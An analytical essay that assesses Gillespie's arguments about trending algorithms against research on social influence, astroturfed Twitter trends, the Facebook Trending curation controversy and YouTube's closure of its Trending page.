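Fans of *American Top 40* argued about songs and artists, and critics argued about the show. Gillespie says they could do this without knowing how *Billboard* counted. The users who resented Black Twitter's topics were objecting to other people, and the Occupy supporters who suspected censorship were accusing a company. So people may care about lists, companies and one another, and the algorithm may be incidental.

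Gillespie notes that when Google became famous, people joked about it, turned its name into a verb and argued about whether it was objective, but they were talking about the website or the company. Algorithms drew attention later, once people realised how much social media depended on them and once particular ones had caused controversy. By the time he wrote the chapter, people were discussing the algorithms themselves, such as Google's and the one behind Facebook's news feed. The use of a calculation to make the selection had come to matter in itself. He adds that this happens at work too, where police officers, for example, tell stories about the predictive software that has changed their jobs.

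Gillespie gives little evidence for this shift. His main examples are CNN's reports and users who celebrate or condemn a hashtag's place on the list, and these fit the rival explanation equally well. The anthropologist Nick Seaver offers a better example, though only as an illustration, in Social Science Space's *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018). A dating site user has a theory about how the matching algorithm works and changes what she does to suit it. Her theory may be wrong, but the site's engineers still have to allow for the odd behaviour it causes, so she ends up changing the system. A list of results alone would not explain what she does, because she is acting on an idea of the algorithm.

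Gillespie largely accepts that charts did all this without algorithms, and even describes *Billboard* as the trending algorithm of *American Top 40*. The difference he sees is speed. Platforms calculate trends almost in real time and show them to users who can join in at once. Kasem's listeners could buy a record, but they had to wait for a later countdown to see whether it had climbed.

Gillespie also points out that the platforms that measure popularity often distribute the material too, and so have an interest in the result. This is not entirely new, since American Tobacco both sponsored *Your Hit Parade* and compiled its rankings. Speed is more likely to be a real difference, although it is one of degree.

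The most serious difficulty is that people can't dispute an algorithm if they don't know it exists. Gillespie thinks people who worry about ignorant users underestimate those users' unspoken doubts and occasional outrage. He expects people to care about the politics of algorithms when they see themselves, their knowledge or their community represented in a way they reject. He notes that listeners did not simply accept the *Billboard* charts, even though the charts' biases were hidden.

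A study of Facebook from the same period supports only part of this. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 users and found that 25 did not know that an algorithm chose what appeared in their news feeds. Participants had often assumed that friends were choosing to exclude them. When the researchers showed them what had been left out, those who had not known about the algorithm were surprised and angry at first, and participants were most upset when posts by close friends and family were missing. Most were satisfied with their feeds by the end of the study. So people did care about the selection once they saw it, but they needed researchers to show it to them. A news feed is also personal, whereas anyone can look at a trending list and notice that a topic is missing.

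Even a public list can hide a bias. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reports that after the music industry adopted SoundScan, which collected sales data electronically from shops, a technological disparity in the system reduced the impact of stores with Black customers on the sales figures. Black consumers therefore had less influence on the chart. Someone listening to a countdown could not have detected this. Gillespie's expectation is reasonable for people who can see that a list misrepresents them, but many will have no way of finding out.

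### What counts as the algorithm

Some of these difficulties come from the word "algorithm". Paul Dourish (2016), in *Algorithms and their others*, recommends that scholars use it with some precision and keep in mind what it means to computer scientists. He distinguishes the procedure from the code that carries it out and from the machines that run the code. Much of any program is not an algorithm in this sense, because it reads files, checks for errors or keeps records. The hardware matters separately because faster computers can, for example, make new kinds of nuclear weapons simulation practical without any change to the algorithm.

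Dourish's reason for this care is practical. He thinks critics who give the word their own meaning are unlikely to persuade the people who build the systems. He applies the distinction to the missing Occupy hashtag. Twitter's engineers could have explained the formula, but that would not have fully explained the outcome, which also depended on what millions of people were tweeting at the time.

In Dourish's terms, Gillespie's title is an overstatement, because people see and argue about the output of a whole system, and the algorithm is only one part of it. But Dourish also remarks that it is odd, for someone trained in computer science, to find algorithms discussed in newspapers and coffee shops. Gillespie wants to explain this change, and the people having these conversations don't use the engineers' definition of "algorithm".

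Seaver's working definition of an algorithm is "whatever someone says it is". Like Gillespie in the keyword essay, he stresses the engineers' choices that the textbook definition leaves out. Facebook's news feed works as it does because of many human decisions, and if it works differently next week, people will have changed it. He therefore defines algorithms as culture, meaning collections of human practices.

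Seaver's claim sounds like Gillespie's but is different. For Seaver, a ranking system that a company never shows to anyone is already culture, because people made it and keep adjusting it. Gillespie agrees that culture enters an algorithm's design, but he focuses mainly on what happens when people outside the company see the results and begin to talk about them. Seaver's version is easier to defend, since nobody doubts that people build these systems, but only Gillespie's explains why a trending list would provoke an argument about who belongs to the public.

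## What happens when people act on trending lists

Gillespie makes or borrows three claims about how people respond to trending lists, but *#Trendingistrending* offers no data of its own on any of them. On the claim that a list makes the topics on it even more popular, he says only that other people's research offers some evidence. Lists also reward sudden surges, and he suggests that this may speed up public discussion. He is more confident that people who want a place on a list act strategically to get one. Here he cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who pointed out that people, unlike natural objects, know when someone is studying them and act accordingly.

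### Does a list amplify what it shows?

Gillespie suggests two ways that measuring popularity can increase it. Platforms put popular items where more people will see them, and some people treat popularity as a sign of quality. Buying from the bestseller list is a better choice than buying at random, so books that sell well early go on to sell more. Spotify's page for an artist opens with five songs, chosen by how often listeners have played them and how new they are. Visitors are more likely to play those five, and newcomers may judge the artist by them. Gillespie expects this feedback loop to be stronger for trending lists, because users see what is popular while they can still add to its popularity.

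Gillespie cites an experiment by Salganik and Watts (2008), *Leading the Herd Astray*. They set up a website where 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. After the first visitors had produced a ranking, the researchers inverted it for some later visitors. The least popular song received the download count of the most popular, the second least popular received that of the second most popular, and so on. Other visitors saw the true counts or none at all.

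Visitors downloaded songs that only appeared to be hits, so for most songs the false popularity became real over time. But the best songs eventually recovered. The false ranking also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.

In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt describes one way such a recovery can happen. Many people may follow the crowd while a substantial minority choose what they think is best. The minority's choices make the better option look more popular, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too.

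In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (2012), Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues reanalysed data on 14,000 users of an experimental music market, separating the decision to try a song from the decision to download it. They found that popularity affected only which songs people tried. If trending lists work the same way, they can get people to look at a topic without making them care about it.

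The effect of a trending list is harder to measure on a real platform. Goncalves and Ng cite an estimate that trending videos on YouTube received 50 to 100 times as many views as other videos. But YouTube selected videos partly because their views were already growing quickly, so many of them would have done well without the list.

### One extra tweet a minute

Someone who tweets #SuperBowl may have seen it on the trending list, seen a friend use it, or be watching the game, so it is hard to tell whether the list influenced them. To isolate the list's effect, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, studied hashtags that organised campaigns had pushed onto Twitter's list, with no outside event to explain the interest.

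The Turkish data covered 418 hashtags from July 2019, many of them used for illegal advertising or political slogans. The people promoting these hashtags used many hijacked accounts, whose tweets soon disappeared. The Indian data covered 75 hashtags from the 2019 general election, when volunteers for the governing party, the BJP, posted prepared messages at agreed times.

Schlessinger and colleagues removed the campaigns' own tweets and divided the rest into two groups. If a user followed someone who had already tweeted the hashtag, they assumed that the user had seen it there. If not, they assumed that the user had found it on the trending list. They then checked whether tweets from the second group jumped when the hashtag reached the list, using this model:

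log E(Y) = α + λD + τt + γ(D × t) + βE + ξ

Y is the number of tweets with the hashtag in a given period. D is 1 when the hashtag is trending and 0 otherwise. The terms with t allow for existing growth and for any change in that growth after the hashtag trends. E accounts for tweets by people who had probably seen the hashtag through someone they followed, and ξ accounts for lasting differences between hashtags. α is a constant. λ is the effect of the list. Because the model uses a logarithm, a λ of about 0.47 means 60% more tweets and a λ of about 0.83 means 130% more.

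Estimates of the rise in new tweets within five minutes of a hashtag trending ranged from roughly 60 to 130%. The hashtags had so little traffic that this amounted to only about one extra tweet a minute. In Turkey, moving into the top ten added about 4%, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

The list did reach different people, though. Users who apparently found a hashtag on the list were less active and had fewer followers than those who saw it through someone they followed. In India, about 40% of the first group's followers then encountered the hashtag through them, compared with about 20% for the second group. A party that wants to reach people outside its own circle may value this more than the number of tweets suggests.

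The true effect could be larger. The BJP's main account had 17.4 million followers by January 2022, and once an account like that used a hashtag, the researchers counted all its followers as having seen it there. They therefore misclassified anyone who missed the tweet and found the hashtag on the trending list. The study also left out people who read, liked or retweeted something without writing a tweet. But some users may have found a hashtag through Twitter's recommendations, which would make the list's effect look larger than it was.

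The result may not apply to spontaneous trends. Few people have much to say about a gambling advertisement, but news of an earthquake or a celebrity's death might draw many more people into the conversation. Such news also reaches people in other ways, so the list might add little. Gillespie remarks that a trend on Twitter seems to confirm itself, because anyone who clicks on it finds a conversation already in progress. In the Turkish cases, people who clicked often found almost nothing, since the tweets that created the trend were gone. The study is good evidence that a place on the list doesn't make a topic popular by itself, but weaker evidence of how much the list adds to discussion of a topic that already interests people.

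### Does trending speed up discussion?

Gillespie argues that because trending algorithms measure a short period, anyone who wants to start a trend has to make a conversation grow quickly and widely. He compares this pressure with the sound bite, the short statement that suits television news, and with people who race to post the first comment under an article whether or not they have anything to say. But he acknowledges that people suspected popular culture of speeding up long before Twitter existed.

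The Indian campaigns support a narrow version of this argument. Volunteers posted at the same time because Twitter's algorithm detected sudden growth, so the algorithm affected when they posted. Schlessinger and colleagues also found that the boost from trending faded quickly. Neither finding shows that trending lists sped up public discussion as a whole. Showing that would require comparing it with similar discussion without trending lists.

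YouTube's trending list changed much more slowly than Twitter's, even though YouTube took account of a video's age and how fast its views were growing. Goncalves and Ng recorded the list four times a day in 104 countries from July 2022 to June 2025. Videos stayed on it for a median of about nine days, and 91% stayed for at least two days. If trending lists do speed up discussion, the effect probably depends on how a platform designs them.

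### Buying and organising a trend

The evidence that people act strategically is much stronger. In India, 62 of the 75 campaigns got their hashtag onto the national list on the day they had planned. The participants were real supporters, and their hashtags looked much like ordinary political ones. Twitter's users couldn't see the organisation behind them, so coordinated activity looked like spontaneous public interest. This is known as astroturfing.

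In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) found agencies in Turkey that openly sold places on Twitter's trending list and even advertised themselves through fake trends. The researchers identified more than 19,000 fake trends and at least 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. Some accounts were bots, and others belonged to real people who did not know that someone else was using them. Fake trends made up at least 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends and at least 20% of the top ten worldwide. These figures are minimums because they cover only one kind of manipulation.

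The researchers told Twitter about the problem in July 2019 and again in June 2020, but it was still going on in February 2021. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, counted about 29,000 fake trends from 2015 to 2022. Twitter removed large numbers of bots several times, but the operators soon replaced them. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, about 200 bots promoted a Turkish phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter". The phrase reached first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

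The results varied widely. Only the bots used a hashtag advertising a café. Bots were also the first to push a slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 election, but well-known users adopted it and it spread. A hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" caused a public controversy, and researchers in at least five academic studies mistook it for a spontaneous expression of opinion. They read the trend as a sign of what the public thought, as Gillespie says people do.

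Some buyers may pay for one extra tweet a minute because they overestimate what a trend will do for them. Others may want the place on the list itself, because it lets a party or a company present itself as popular, and journalists may report it. The second explanation would fit Gillespie's argument, since the list would then be valuable because of what people take it to mean. The figures show that many people thought a place on the list was worth having, whatever it did for their message, but counts of tweets can't show which explanation is right.

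People can also act on popularity without cheating, by making things that resemble what is already successful. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,008 participants and small black-and-white images. Each participant looked at up to 12 images, chose one, changed 1 to 24 of its 256 pixels, and added the result to the collection. Their goal was to make an image that later participants would choose. Only half of the 128 collections showed how often earlier participants had chosen each image.

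The collections that showed popularity became less varied, and success was more unequal. Participants were more likely to extend an existing pattern and less likely to turn an image into something fundamentally different. Separate judges rated these images less creative and less attractive for most of the experiment, although the gap narrowed or perhaps reversed towards the end.

This result goes beyond the music experiment, where visitors could only choose among finished songs. The result also fits Gillespie's view that people who make culture anticipate how others will value it. But participants saw total popularity rather than sudden surges, and they were told to compete for attention. Gautheron and colleagues note that earlier studies found no such popularity bias on Twitter, where people have less at stake in what they post.

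### The people behind Facebook Trending

Facebook introduced a trending list in 2014. Twitter mostly listed bare hashtags and phrases, while Facebook showed topics with short descriptions, more like news headlines. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported that a team of contractors, many of them young journalism graduates, wrote the descriptions and chose among the topics the software found. They also had instructions to avoid news about Facebook. In a second report, a former member of the team alleged that colleagues had routinely passed over topics of interest to conservatives.

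Facebook said it had found no evidence of this and that it had rules to keep the work consistent and neutral. It published its guidelines after someone leaked them to the *Guardian*, and invited conservative leaders to a meeting. Some other former curators defended the process, while others described a sexist and unpleasant workplace.

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican John Thune, wrote to Facebook to ask whether curators had "manipulated" the list by excluding conservative stories or adding ones that weren't trending. It also asked whether the company kept records of these decisions and requested a list of every story curators had removed or added since January 2014.

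Gillespie responded within days in the Social Media Collective's *Facebook Trending*. He thought people were most shocked that any humans were involved, and argued that some had to be. Software can detect that certain words are suddenly common, but someone has to decide how broad a topic should be. A primary election in Indiana could be a topic in itself, part of the contest for the Republican nomination, or several smaller topics, such as Donald Trump's victory and another politician's reaction to it. The software can group the posts in any of these ways, but it has no basis for choosing one.

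Gillespie found the word "manipulated" confusing because there was no untouched list to compare with Facebook's. He thought the questions about records were more useful, since they implied that the choices were important enough for the public to examine.

Gillespie did not accept that what Facebook did was fine just because people are always involved. In a second post for the Social Media Collective, he argued that people can organise their work in ways that limit bias, as journalists try to do through professional standards and editorial oversight. Facebook had instead organised editorial work as piecework. "This is not the news room, it's the secretarial pool," he wrote. Facebook paid the curators by the hour, gave them rising quotas, and kept them apart from its permanent staff. Under its guidelines, they had to follow rules for capitalising descriptions and mark a topic as a national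 story if it led at least five of ten chosen news sites.

Gillespie saw any neglect of conservative topics as a symptom of this arrangement. That is plausible, but he relied on press reports and leaked documents, which weren't enough to establish whether the neglect had happened. He only suspected that overworked curators might have indulged their own political preferences.

Gillespie also noted that Facebook personalised its trending list according to users' locations and the pages they had liked. Two people arguing about what Facebook had left out might therefore have been looking at different lists. It was hard to call a personalised list either the news or a measure of what "we" were discussing.

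The affair gives better evidence than the chapter does that people care about the algorithm itself. Many readers had assumed that a calculation produced the list, and were angry to learn that people had influenced it. Their idea of an algorithm affected how they reacted, even though it was wrong. The anger also had an older cause. Conservatives had accused journalists of liberal bias for decades, and would probably have objected to the same choices in a newspaper.

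In August 2016 Facebook stopped employing people to write descriptions for its trending list and automated more of the process. Within days the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly. Gillespie's first post might have led readers to expect this kind of failure, because a surge of interest in a story doesn't show that the story is true. In January 2017 the company began looking for topics that many publishers were covering and showing everyone in a region the same list. It closed the feature in 2018, as Schlessinger and colleagues also note, and said that people found it less and less useful.

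### Where the lists are now

YouTube has also closed its general Trending page. Android Authority's *YouTube is killing its Trending page a decade after its debut* (2025) gave the closing date as 21 July 2025. According to PPC Land's *YouTube closes trending page after a decade of operation*, a separate page for popular gaming videos would remain, and YouTube planned to add charts for more categories.

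A YouTube representative told Tubefilter, in *YouTube replaces Trending tab with charts*, that one list could capture the viral videos "that everyone was talking about" when the Trending page opened in 2015, but that there were now many smaller trends among different groups of fans. 9to5Google's *YouTube removing the Trending page in favor of Charts, recommendations* adds that viewers increasingly learned about trends from recommendations, search suggestions, comments and short videos. In Gillespie's terms, YouTube no longer thought it was useful to describe its audience as one calculated public. The company also had a commercial interest in personal feeds, so this may not be the whole reason.

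YouTube still publishes a list of the year's top trends, and in December 2025 it added a summary of each user's own viewing. Breuer (2025) describes the summary as the first of its kind on the site in *Check out the top YouTube trends of 2025*.

Trend analysis on X (formerly Twitter) has also become a service for businesses. In *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in October that bots based on X's Grok AI model would search posts and brand mentions and offer marketers information about trends. This is closer to the audience research that platforms have always done for advertisers than to a public list. Snapchat's system also works in the background, so trend detection can affect what people see even where there is no list to discuss.

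Gillespie's claim that trending lists had become part of culture could still be right even though two prominent ones are gone. But his argument depends on people being able to see the same result and dispute what it implies about them. People can still do this with a music chart, although it describes a narrower public, but doing it with a personal feed is much harder.
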